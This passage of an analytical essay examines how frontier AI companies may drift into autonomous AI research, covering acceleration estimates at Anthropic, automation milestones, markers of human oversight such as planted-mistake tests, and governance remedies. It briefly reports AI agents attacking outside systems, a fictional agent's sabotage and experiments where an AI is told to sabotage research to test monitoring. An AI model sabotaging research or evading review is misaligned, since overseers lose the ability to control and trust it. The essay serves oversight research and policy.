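This is the most serious alternative to METR's explanation. It fits the lower figure for all developers, and METR thinks that factors other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025. It also explains why the faster pace has lasted a year, since OpenAI's progress stayed at its new speed after 2024. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing the current pace mostly to AI, so outsiders can't weigh them against this alternative. A second break in OpenAI's trend would count against the alternative, because OpenAI's agents now do a lot of research too.

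Davidson combines the two explanations. He thinks that AI has increased useful research labour much more than he expected, but that some of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning making AI easier to improve.

Another doubt is whether the trend is really accelerating, because one unusually good model can make scores jump, and a line drawn through the jump looks steeper. For example, if an index normally rises 15 points a year and a single model adds another 10, the index gains 25 points that year. That looks like an acceleration of about 1.7 times, but the next year the index gains 15 again.

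Mowshowitz writes that the results from public models alone could be explained by a jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change in the rate of improvement. But the internal models kept improving at the faster rate, which rules out a jump by itself. Including the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

A jump could still explain part of the acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fitted quite well. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to make use of the model, raised that figure to 1.69. The commenter guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times its earlier level for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently.

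The same post lists reasons to distrust the index altogether. Its error bars are large. Benchmark designers respond to new models, and developers train models with benchmarks in mind, which could produce straight lines that have little to do with underlying ability. Hiring also matters, since two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it.

These objections make the size of AI's contribution much less certain than the word "doubling" suggests. They are weaker against the claim that AI was speeding up research at all. Anthropic said the effect was significant even in its August report, which it wrote to argue that it was below the threshold.

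### Delegation came first

Anthropic delegated a large part of its research to AI before it declared anything about its threshold. The figures below come from different measurements, so they don't form a single trend, but they do show the order of events.

| Date in 2026 | How staff used AI | Anthropic's position on acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude led less than 1 percent of research and development | Very low risk from automated research |
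| March and April | Research staff estimated a fourfold uplift | A doubling would take about ten times the uplift so far |
| August | Claude led about 26 percent | AI speeds up research, but by less than a factor of two |
| October to 2 November | Staff polls suggested a twelvefold uplift | The company may soon meet the threshold |
| 10 November | No new figure | The company has met the threshold on expected progress |

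In October, staff reported less than a third of the uplift Anthropic had thought was needed to double progress, yet METR estimated that progress had already about doubled. Anthropic had expected the threshold to be much further away than it was. This is a particular danger of gradual delegation, because a team that believes it is far from a threshold has no reason to discuss whether to cross it.

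No public document records a decision by Anthropic that AI should double the pace of research, or that the company was ready for it to do so. If its business plan depends on automating AI research, Anthropic did choose that direction. Its leaders also made dated decisions along the way, such as when to give most employees access to each new model. But these decisions were about business strategy or a particular model. The "determination" the company made on 10 November was a finding about its rate of progress and did not authorize it to go further.

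According to 杨, the 2 November filing states that Anthropic has no plans to let Claude design and build later frontier models entirely by itself, without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if this becomes technically possible. This statement shows that Anthropic is not drifting toward that point without noticing.

The case therefore supports only part of the argument about drift. Research sped up through many separate uses of AI, Anthropic neared the threshold sooner than it expected, and its leaders recognised this after most of the change had happened. However, the threshold measures speed, not autonomy, and METR found people still doing the most important work. Anthropic also had a written threshold and let outsiders study it, so the case is a poor guide to what a less watchful company would notice.

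### After the declaration

The declaration commits Anthropic to the security and monitoring work in its policy, but doesn't require it to pause or to give any task back to people. Anthropic must also seek an outside review when a model crosses the threshold. The November finding was about overall progress rather than a specific model, so it isn't clear whether that requirement applies yet.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called in September for the industry to slow down, naming AI that builds the next generation of AI as his first concern. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down alone, and the November declaration didn't change this. A week later, in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic still proposed to begin selling shares "as soon as practicable".

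In the 2 November filing, Anthropic said it was considering an update to its policy to preserve human control. Anthropic hasn't made this change yet, but it may be the most relevant one. Depending on the wording, it could set a rule for how much people must still do, which the company's threshold for acceleration has never included.

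## What would show that research had become autonomous in practice?

The most direct test would be to remove the people and see whether the research slowed down. No company is likely to do that with its whole staff, so the evidence has to come from partial tests and indirect signs. Most of these can mislead, and the most useful ones depend on records that only the company has.

### Taking the people away

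Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, counts AI research as fully automated if firing all of the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25 percent. She calls the 25 percent threshold "pretty arbitrary". She also defines three milestones, adequacy, parity and supremacy, and applies each to AI research and to AI production, which covers the chips, factories, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI.

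| Milestone | In AI research | In AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AIs alone make at least some progress | Machines alone produce at least something |
| Parity | Losing the AIs would slow research more than losing all the people | Losing the AIs would slow production more than losing all the people |
| Supremacy | Research would go faster without people | Production would go faster without people |

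Automation in farming hasn't even reached adequacy. If nobody could do any farm work, the combine harvesters would stand idle and we would starve. Chess is at the other extreme, since a person who teams up with a chess computer only hinders it.

In April, Cotra thought AI research probably hadn't reached adequacy. She expected agents left alone to get badly stuck and progress to stop within weeks. But she wouldn't have been totally shocked to learn that research had already reached adequacy, and she expected it to get there within a couple of years, with parity perhaps two years later. By November she thought progress might be much faster. After reading METR's study of Anthropic, she wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

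The share of research speed lost by removing people and the share lost by removing AI don't have to add up to 100 percent. In the AI 2027 scenario, for example, OpenBrain in June 2027 would lose 50 percent of its speed without its people and 90 percent without its AI. OpenBrain has therefore passed parity but is well short of Cotra's full automation.

We can't tell from uplift figures whether research is autonomous. When Anthropic's staff say that AI makes them twelve times as fast, they are estimating what they would lose without AI, and research could still stop on the day they left.

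Unlike the capability thresholds in developers' safety policies, the removal test measures what people contribute in the time they have. But it measures only their effect on speed. If a company's staff spent their days vetoing risky experiments, firing them might speed up the research, so the company would count as fully automated even though people were deciding which experiments could go ahead.

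Adequacy would also be easy to miss because, as Cotra points out, nobody would bother to hand research over to AIs that could barely do it.

### Could anyone run part of the test?

METR has tried taking AI away from people, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes how this became harder. METR's earlier trial, which collected data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20 percent. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers, but many declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Their absence probably made the benefit of AI look smaller than it was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

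A test that removed people could have the opposite problem, because teams would probably volunteer the projects that agents already do well.

In a March 2026 paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Chan and colleagues propose something close to a partial removal test. They would give the same research tasks to people alone, AI alone and mixed teams, with rules fixed in advance for how the mixed teams work. Better results from the mixed teams than from AI alone would show that oversight still improves the work, provided the people in those teams mostly oversee the agents. If people and agents instead work on separate pieces, the result would be little evidence about oversight.

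Anthropic's April experiment on weak supervisors covered part of this by comparing agents with people, but only on a problem that people had chosen.

The author suggests a small removal test within a company's normal work. The company would pick some of its experiments at random and let agents take them from question to conclusion with no human decisions. It would keep automated monitoring on and would not use the results in the next model until someone had checked them.

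Suppose half of a team's experiments normally produce something useful. A 25 percent loss would reduce that to 37.5 percent. The team would need about 240 experiments in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. The invented team from earlier, which runs 200 experiments a week, could finish in about two and a half weeks.

The result would probably overstate the agents' abilities, though, because for a few weeks they could rely on questions that people had already raised and code that people had organised. Agents that manage well for two weeks might be unable to make progress after six months, and a test that long would harm the company much more if it went badly.

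### What a company could measure

Without a removal test, a company has to look for signs of autonomy in its ordinary work. Chan and colleagues describe fourteen measurements in four groups. The last column below combines their comments on timing with my own judgement.

| Group | What the company would measure | When it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Scores on research tasks; AI alone against people and mixed teams; how often oversight catches deliberate sabotage; signs of misalignment; computing power needed for a given score | Task scores early; computing power late, once better methods are in use |
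| Surveys | How much staff use AI and gain from it; AI's part in high-stakes decisions | As habits change, if staff notice |
| Operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work, by level of review; attempts by AI to subvert research | Time use as habits change; defects late |
| Organisation | Number of researchers and spread of their performance; use of computing power; capital share of spending; what AI has permission to do | Permissions early; the others mostly late |

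Scores on research tasks change first, because people rarely hand over a task before AI can do it. But the tests are running out of hard tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, about 12 hours, had a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. There were few very long tasks, and people had often guessed their length instead of timing someone doing them.

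Tests also provide the least evidence about direction-setting. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) arrange research tasks on a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by experiments, ideas and, at the top, strategy. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs, and warn that there may be little evidence of progress there until shortly before full automation. As a partial solution, they suggest watching how quickly AI climbs from one rung to the next. Kinniment and colleagues have since tested a few tasks that need judgement about direction, but they too find that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

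Measuring how researchers spend their time comes closer to showing what happens in practice. Chan and colleagues suggest software that sorts the activity on researchers' screens into categories such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI's work. A shift from doing experiments to directing agents would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and staff might not want to be monitored.

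How the company adds up the time also matters. The invented team's weekly total never changes, so only the time per experiment would reveal the problem. Review time can also rise at first because agents produce more to review, then fall because people stop reviewing it. A manager who saw only the later fall might think oversight had become more efficient.

Capital share is the percentage of research spending that goes on computing power. Most companies could calculate it from their accounts, but it is a poor guide to autonomy. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on research staff and $4 billion on computing, which gives a capital share of 80 percent. The share would rise to 89 percent if the company halved its spending on staff because agents had taken over their work, but it would rise by the same amount if the company kept everyone and doubled its spending on computing for a large training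 run.

Chan and colleagues mention the broader question of how far research could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. This is closer to Cotra's production milestones than to the question of who runs a laboratory.

The number of researchers is likely to be a late sign of autonomous research. It may even grow while AI takes over most tasks, because people become more valuable in the tasks that remain. Toner and colleagues add that AI could sideline employees before hiring and firing patterns change. A company could therefore have autonomous research while it is still fully staffed.

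The most useful early sign may be a change in the list of what agents can do without asking, such as changing live code, starting a training run or deploying a model. Somebody usually has to grant each permission before agents can use it, so the list can change before the research does, and each change can be dated. In the hypothetical two-year company from the section on safety policies, a good permission list would have recorded the end of code review by month 6, when people were still changing a quarter of the agents' recommendations.

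Written permissions can differ from practice. Chan and colleagues warn that companies may grant exceptions easily and that human approval may be "perfunctory". A listed approval requirement is reassuring only if people sometimes refuse requests.

One proposed way to check whether people still direct the research is a short survey each time the company makes a high-stakes decision, such as launching a large training run. Researchers would report whether AI generated the options, whether people adopted its recommendation without much change, and what oversight people carried out. This would help distinguish choosing a direction from picking among options an agent wrote. But the answers are subjective, and researchers may not want to admit how little they contributed.

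Another test is to compare defects in AI's work at different levels of human review. If reviewed work turns out no better than unreviewed work, the reviewers may not be adding much. Or they may have been given the hardest work, which would make good reviewers look useless. A company could avoid this problem by choosing at random what people review, but it would still have to wait for the defects to appear, which can take years in research.

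### Following decisions through the loop

Several of these measurements each cover only one part of the research process. To tell whether people still affect the whole process, a company should look at how often human review changes what happens, how long agents work without a human decision, and who chooses the next experiment.

Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how often people review or intervene in AI's work. A more revealing measure is how often people change the outcome of the work, for example by cancelling an experiment or rejecting a result. The company should count only changes that affect what the agents do next or what goes into the model, not changes to wording.

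The share of recommendations that people change doesn't show, on its own, whether they review carefully. If agents make bad recommendations 1.25 percent of the time and reviewers catch 80 percent of them, people change 1 percent of all recommendations. They also change 1 percent if agents make bad recommendations 10 percent of the time and reviewers catch only 10 percent of them.

The company can distinguish these cases by giving its reviewers some deliberately bad recommendations. Out of 50, careful reviewers would catch about 40 and careless ones about 5. This test adapts an experiment that Chan and colleagues propose, in which a company instructs an AI to sabotage research and counts how often oversight catches it. The planted mistakes must resemble the ones agents actually make, because reviewers who spot a missing file may still miss a misleading comparison. Reviewers may also read more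 carefully than usual if they know a test is coming.

The second marker, the longest stretch of work without a human decision, is the author's own suggestion. In the sparse attention experiment, for example, an agent tests one pattern, finds it too slow, tries a second, attributes a poor score to the training data, cleans the data and tries again. If a researcher first looks at the work after twelve such steps, the stretch is twelve steps long, and the agent may have spent two weeks on a question that nobody asked.

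A company should count how many choices the agents make between human decisions, rather than how many days pass. A large training run can go for three weeks with nothing to decide, whereas a group of agents may make hundreds of choices overnight. The company should also track the typical stretch between human decisions, because the longest one could come from a single forgotten project.

Companies already keep many of the records needed to measure the longest stretch of work without a human decision. METR, for example, used 5,305 transcripts of its own technical staff working with Claude Code to study how much AI raised their productivity. It is harder to decide what counts as a human decision. If a researcher clicks "continue" without reading anything, the click shouldn't end the stretch, but a log may record only the click. A company could make its longest stretch look much shorter by asking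 people for pointless approvals.

Toner and colleagues propose comparing how much computing power goes to experiments designed mainly by people and how much goes to experiments designed mainly by AI. They see the split as a sign of how far company leaders trust AI's research taste.

Counting experiments instead would give a very different result. Suppose agents choose 1,000 small experiments that use 10 chip-hours each, while people choose ten large ones that use 9,000 each. Agents have chosen 99 percent of the experiments, but those experiments use only 10 percent of the computing power. The company would be wrong to say that AI directs nearly all its research, although the small experiments may well influence which large ones people choose.

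I expect the agents' share of computing power to change later than the other markers. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball writes that if chips stay scarce, companies will still divide them among projects through bureaucracy and internal politics, which seem much harder to automate than coding. The agents' share could therefore stay low until a company trusts them with its largest experiments. Even then, the company could credit an experiment to the person who approved it rather than the agent that thought of it.

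### Can several markers do better than one line?

The table gives the author's assessment of the main markers. "Gaming" includes choosing a flattering definition as well as changing the work to improve the number.

| Marker | Would it catch gradual change? | How easily could a company game it? | Could outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal test, from Cotra | Yes, if repeated | Easily, by choosing suitable projects | Only if invited |
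| Scores on research tasks | Partly; weak on direction-setting | Fairly easily, by training for the tests | Yes, for public models |
| Human time per experiment | Yes | Fairly easily, by splitting experiments | No |
| Capital share | Poorly | Fairly easily, by reclassifying spending | Roughly, from accounts |
| Permission list | Yes, with dates | Easily, with token approvals | Only if published |
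| Outcomes changed by review | Yes | Easily, with pointless changes | No |
| Planted mistakes caught (author's variant) | Yes, if repeated | Less easily, if outsiders plant them | Only if invited |
| Longest stretch without a human decision (author's own) | Yes | Easily, with token approvals | No |
| Computing power directed by AI, from Toner and colleagues | Yes, but probably late | Fairly easily, by crediting people | No |

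The last column is the most discouraging, because the signs outsiders can see, task scores and perhaps rough spending, are among the weakest signs of who runs the research. Outsiders with inside access can learn much more. According to METR's description, quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic even gave METR forecasts for a future model.

Ball doubts that anyone will see automated research "happen" at a particular moment. He thinks it will take place almost entirely behind closed doors and that "in some important sense it is already happening". He compares the public to a bystander watching one car pass at 200 miles an hour and another at 300, who may barely notice a difference that is enormous to the people inside.

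Anthropic's experience supports him. Even after weeks inside the company, METR couldn't say for certain whether the July models had crossed an early warning threshold.

Research that becomes autonomous step by step has no single starting date, but a company can date many of the steps. It can record when it let agents merge code, when it stopped requiring people to read the results, and when agents first started a large experiment by themselves. Together, these dates show how the research became autonomous.

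Several markers are therefore better than one, provided they measure different things. Suppose each of five markers detects autonomous research 70 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 20 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, requiring at least three of the five to agree raises detection to 84 percent and cuts false alarms to 6 percent. Real markers won't be fully independent. For example, if the company's logs count every click as a human decision, several markers that rely on those logs will be wrong in the same way.

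The most convincing evidence would be that agents choose most of the large experiments, people rarely change an outcome, and reviewers miss most planted mistakes. Research with all three features is autonomous in practice, whatever the permission list allows. If reviewers catch nearly all the planted mistakes, people are still an effective check, even if they seldom need to intervene.

No combination of markers can guarantee much warning. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could automate most tasks while one human activity, such as setting the direction, still held back the whole process. Handing that activity to AI might speed up research dramatically but barely change the measurements, so a company that looked only at the average of its markers could miss the most important handover.

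## What could turn gradual delegation into an explicit decision?

For gradual delegation to become an explicit decision, someone at the company would have to decide, on a fixed date or after a defined event, whether AI should run as much of the company's research as it now does. The argument that companies will drift into autonomous research depends on nobody having to decide about the whole research loop. Most proposals for dealing with autonomous research would give people more information or more time, which helps, but a company can have plenty of both and still never decide. Each proposal should therefore be judged on whether anyone has to consider all the delegated tasks together, and on what happens if nobody does.

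### Reviewing everything at once

The most direct remedy is for a company's board to review all delegated research tasks at fixed intervals. How well this works depends on what the board compares the tasks with.

In the invented ten-step team, human time per experiment falls by about 29 percent every quarter, and by 95 percent over nine quarters. If the board had to decide only when the time fell by more than 30 percent in a quarter, it would never have to decide. If it instead had to decide whenever the time had halved since its last decision, it would have to in the third, sixth and ninth quarters.

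The rule also needs a default for when the board hasn't decided. If permissions expired, the team would have to take back all its tasks, which after nine quarters would require 900 hours of human work a week, so nobody would believe the rule would be enforced. A freeze is more credible because agents would keep their current tasks but get no new ones until the board decided.

The closest published proposal tracks computing power rather than tasks. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they use all their chips and that an independent auditor check the figures. Companies would then move chips from capabilities research to safety work and serving customers. In one illustration, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 percent of total computing power. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping this share at 15 percent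 from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

A company-wide cap would prevent the substitution that OpenAI saw in August 2026, when restrictions on its Astra model mostly moved chips to other models. But the cap limits only how much capabilities research a company does, so a company could stay under 15 percent and still let AI direct all of that research.

### Keeping some decisions for people

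OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems. This is a good list of decisions to reserve for people, but OpenAI presents it as current practice, not as a rule.

Even a rule that reserves decisions for people could become ineffective, because the hypothetical company that delegated more every month for two years still had people approving everything at the end. People need enough time for each decision reserved for them. If the ten-step team runs 200 experiments a week and reserves one decision in each, its 50 hours of oversight allow 15 minutes per decision, compared with ten hours per experiment if it reserves only the five largest.

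The agents would still influence those five decisions through the smaller experiments they ran. To limit this, before seeing the agents' recommendation, reviewers could write down what they would do. They would also need to understand the work. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers fully understand how their systems are trained and tested, and not rely on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust the AI.

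### The Beijing red line

In March 2024, scientists from several countries met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They called for a ban on AI systems copying or improving themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance".

If approving each task counts as explicit approval, a company could reach autonomous research without ever breaking this rule. An engineer who accepts an agent's change to the training code has explicitly approved it, and a company that supplies the chips has arguably assisted. The ten-step team would comply in every quarter, even the ninth, when people make only one decision in ten.

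On a stricter reading, people must approve the self-improvement itself. Someone who approves faster attention code has not thereby agreed to a process in which models design their successors. This reading would require a decision about the whole loop, but the sentence's wording does not establish that it is the correct one. Clymer and colleagues write that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear.

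To address gradual delegation, an approval rule would need to require approval for the combined process and make that approval expire after a set time. It would also have to define "improvement", since engineers have long used software to make other software run faster.

### Two thresholds and four measures

Clymer and colleagues tried to make the red line more practical after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, companies, civil society and government. Their April 2025 paper sets two thresholds and lists measures developers should have in place before reaching each one.

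| | Threshold One | Threshold Two |
|---|---|---|
| What AI agents do | Automate most of a company's research and engineering | Improve rapidly to catastrophic capabilities, with little computing power and little human help |
| Indicators | How much code agents write alone; whether they can do tasks that take people weeks; how helpful staff find them | The same, plus the pace of algorithmic progress, uplift in controlled trials and progress on tests of dangerous abilities |
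| Measures | Understand the safety-critical details of training and testing; detect agents that seriously misuse computing power | Tell the home government quickly about catastrophic risks; protect critical software from theft by people or AI |

"Rapidly" means, for example, within a year. "Little computing power" means less than 100 times what leading developers use for training, and "little human help" means at most a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. Catastrophic capabilities are those that could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Clymer and colleagues stress that AI may never reach the second threshold, and propose no single metric for it.

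Threshold One does well on the first half of the test. It is based on what a company would lose without all its agents, so a hundred small handovers count as much as one large one. It fails the second half because a company can cross it without anyone having to make a decision.

Timing is another weakness. The paper estimates that most of the safety practices need more than two years of preparation, so a company that started when the paper came out would not have them ready until after April 2027, but Anthropic may have crossed Threshold One by March 2026.

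### Why researchers doubt red lines

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers what should be done. They invited 182 people and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

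Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought it makes the other risks worse by speeding them all up. In 17 interviews, researchers worried that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. The academics were generally more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers were.

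Participants agreed much less about remedies. They split over whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw practical problems. One said that the more concrete a line is, the less it tracks the danger people care about. For example, a company can check a benchmark score precisely, but the score may have little to do with whether people still control the research. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or feared that enforcement would need unjustifiable surveillance. They also worried about timing, since a line drawn too early could block useful work and one drawn too late would be useless.

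Many of the doubters preferred transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on automation and more visibility into models that companies use only internally. According to the paper's summary, almost all participants favoured such measures, but the results section lists only five who clearly preferred them to fixed lines, often without being asked. The sample wasn't random, one author developed the categories alone, and Claude sorted the answers for the charts. The interviews are therefore better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view.

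One participant, a professor, expected people to become the bottleneck once AI can run whole research cycles, and predicted that "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means." If that is right, a company will face the most pressure to shorten its list of decisions reserved for people when that list matters most. Reporting wouldn't remove the pressure, but it would make it harder for the company to shorten the list quietly.

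### Evaluators inside the company

Dario Amodei proposed a stronger form of transparency when he called for the industry to slow down. The first of three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) is for every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this step alone. In a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same. By November, evaluators had begun work at Anthropic.

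Permanent evaluators are much better suited to detecting gradual change than a single inspection is. They could see that a team stopped reading code in March and stopped checking results in June, even if each change looked minor to the team. They would also reduce a problem that Amodei admitted in his essay. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but he wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that Brittney Ball highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026).

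Access doesn't settle who controls publication, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence showed. It also doesn't give evaluators any power over the company. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The best criticism of the plan is in Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), which objects that bank supervisors matter only because serious government penalties back them up. Evaluators might report that people no longer influence the research, and the company could carry on anyway, though it would then be doing so knowingly rather than drifting. If the company had agreed in advance to freeze new delegation after such a report, the evaluators could force it to make a decision.

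The White House took a softer approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Board oversight could be valuable here because a board is one of the few bodies that can consider a whole company's research at once, although boards could already do that before the accord.

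### What the law requires

Current law covers AI that companies use internally, but mostly through reports about catastrophic risk.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the most direct rules. It applies in full to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Each violation can cost up to $1 million.

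SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by its possible harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company could therefore hand its whole research loop to AI, conclude that this creates no such risk, and still comply. However, the quarterly summaries are already frequent enough for a portfolio review. If the law also required them to list which research decisions people still make, someone at each company would have to look at how much it has delegated overall four times a year.

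New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Incident reporting is a poor way to catch gradual delegation, because research can become autonomous without any safety incident.

In the European Union, companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Under the code, companies must assess the risk of loss of control and consider capabilities such as automating AI research. But the Act's duties depend largely on a company putting a model on the European market, so they might not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. This gap could become important, because half of the 20 participants who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer expected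 companies to keep models capable of AI research internal.

None of these laws requires anyone to decide how much research AI should run. OpenAI has argued that companies should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, which would go further than any of these laws.

### Waiting and pausing

The two-week training pause that OpenAI began in July 2026 showed that a company can interrupt its own research. Some work resumed under tighter controls while other work stayed on hold, and most of the Astra-class experiments that ran until early August tested the safety improvements. OpenAI clearly made a decision, but only after its agents attacked outside systems, much as the discovery of Agent-4's sabotage prompts the vote in AI 2027. When delegation goes smoothly, there is no such incident to prompt a pause.

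Anthropic has since adopted a pause that applies even if nothing has gone wrong. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws on risk assessment, audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement and the overall pace of AI. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

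The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law, as Parekh notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026). Häggström considers it hopelessly inadequate and thinks companies need to stop, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes, optimistically in his view, that explosive self-improvement would take six more generations of models. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and six waits at the proposed legal minimum of 60 days would total 360. The actual delay would be shorter than either total, because the previous model can keep doing research during each wait. Amodei has suggested that the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

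Whether delegation becomes an explicit decision depends less on the length of the 14-day wait than on how it ends. At present, it expires without requiring anyone's approval. If Anthropic instead kept each new model out of capabilities research until a named person approved its use, even a short wait would force the company to decide. That person would have to consider everything the model was about to do, not just the next task.

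A pause that several companies agree on would also weaken the excuse that rivals will race ahead. *Coordinated Pausing* proposed such a scheme several years ago, with pauses tied to tests for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing "automated AI development". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi points out that they asked for the ability to slow down later rather than a slowdown now. A September letter that the New York State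 Assembly (2026) published calls for companies to start negotiating a pacing framework immediately, one that outsiders can verify.

Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has yet agreed on what would trigger such a pause, or even on what pacing means. The choice of trigger matters a lot for drift, because a company short of chips could automate nearly all its research without moving fast enough to trigger an agreement based on speed.

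### The case against forcing the issue

Delay can also hold back safety research. OpenAI wants an automated researcher partly because it could work on alignment, and safety researchers can learn more from studying better models. Amodei himself thinks slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. In three years, someone could make the same argument about today's models.

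Anthropic's waiting period partly answers this objection, because it bans a new model only from capabilities research. Safety researchers can use the model two weeks before capabilities researchers can. But a lot of research serves both purposes. A tool that finds errors in training data makes models both safer and more capable, so people have to decide whether work on it counts as safety or capabilities research. If each team decides separately, a company could again delegate capabilities research to AI gradually, without ever explicitly deciding to.

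If only one company slows down, the main effect may also be that another takes the lead. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead and each 14-day wait delays it by the full 14 days. After six models it has lost 84 days, nearly its whole lead. That delay, which seems trivial to Häggström, could put a company with fewer checks in front. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as the reason no company thinks it can slow down alone. Thompson (2026) also questions motives in *Frontier Overhangs*, arguing that a slower pace would be strategically useful to the leading companies even if they are sincere.

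The worry is weaker for countries than for companies. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's main advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, which a modest slowdown wouldn't remove. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that American rules would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. Both arguments depend on America keeping its advantage in chips and on the rules binding every American company, so neither helps a company that acts alone.

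A company loses much less ground to its rivals by reviewing its delegation than by pausing. If its board spends a day every quarter on the question and then decides to continue, the company loses almost no ground. Reviews are therefore the easiest of these measures for one company to adopt on its own, although a board under competitive pressure may approve whatever it sees.

Finally, people may set a fixed threshold in the wrong place. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that AI might reach a threshold set today without much happening, which would make the threshold look "pretty silly". Anthropic has rewritten its own threshold for AI research several times since 2024. A review date avoids much of this problem because the board asks about the research as it is on that date, so nobody has to predict which level of automation will be dangerous.

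Even with scheduled reviews, a board can drift into delegation by approving the same slide every quarter. To guard against this, the board could write down before each review what evidence would make it refuse, and let the embedded evaluators compare that list with what they found.
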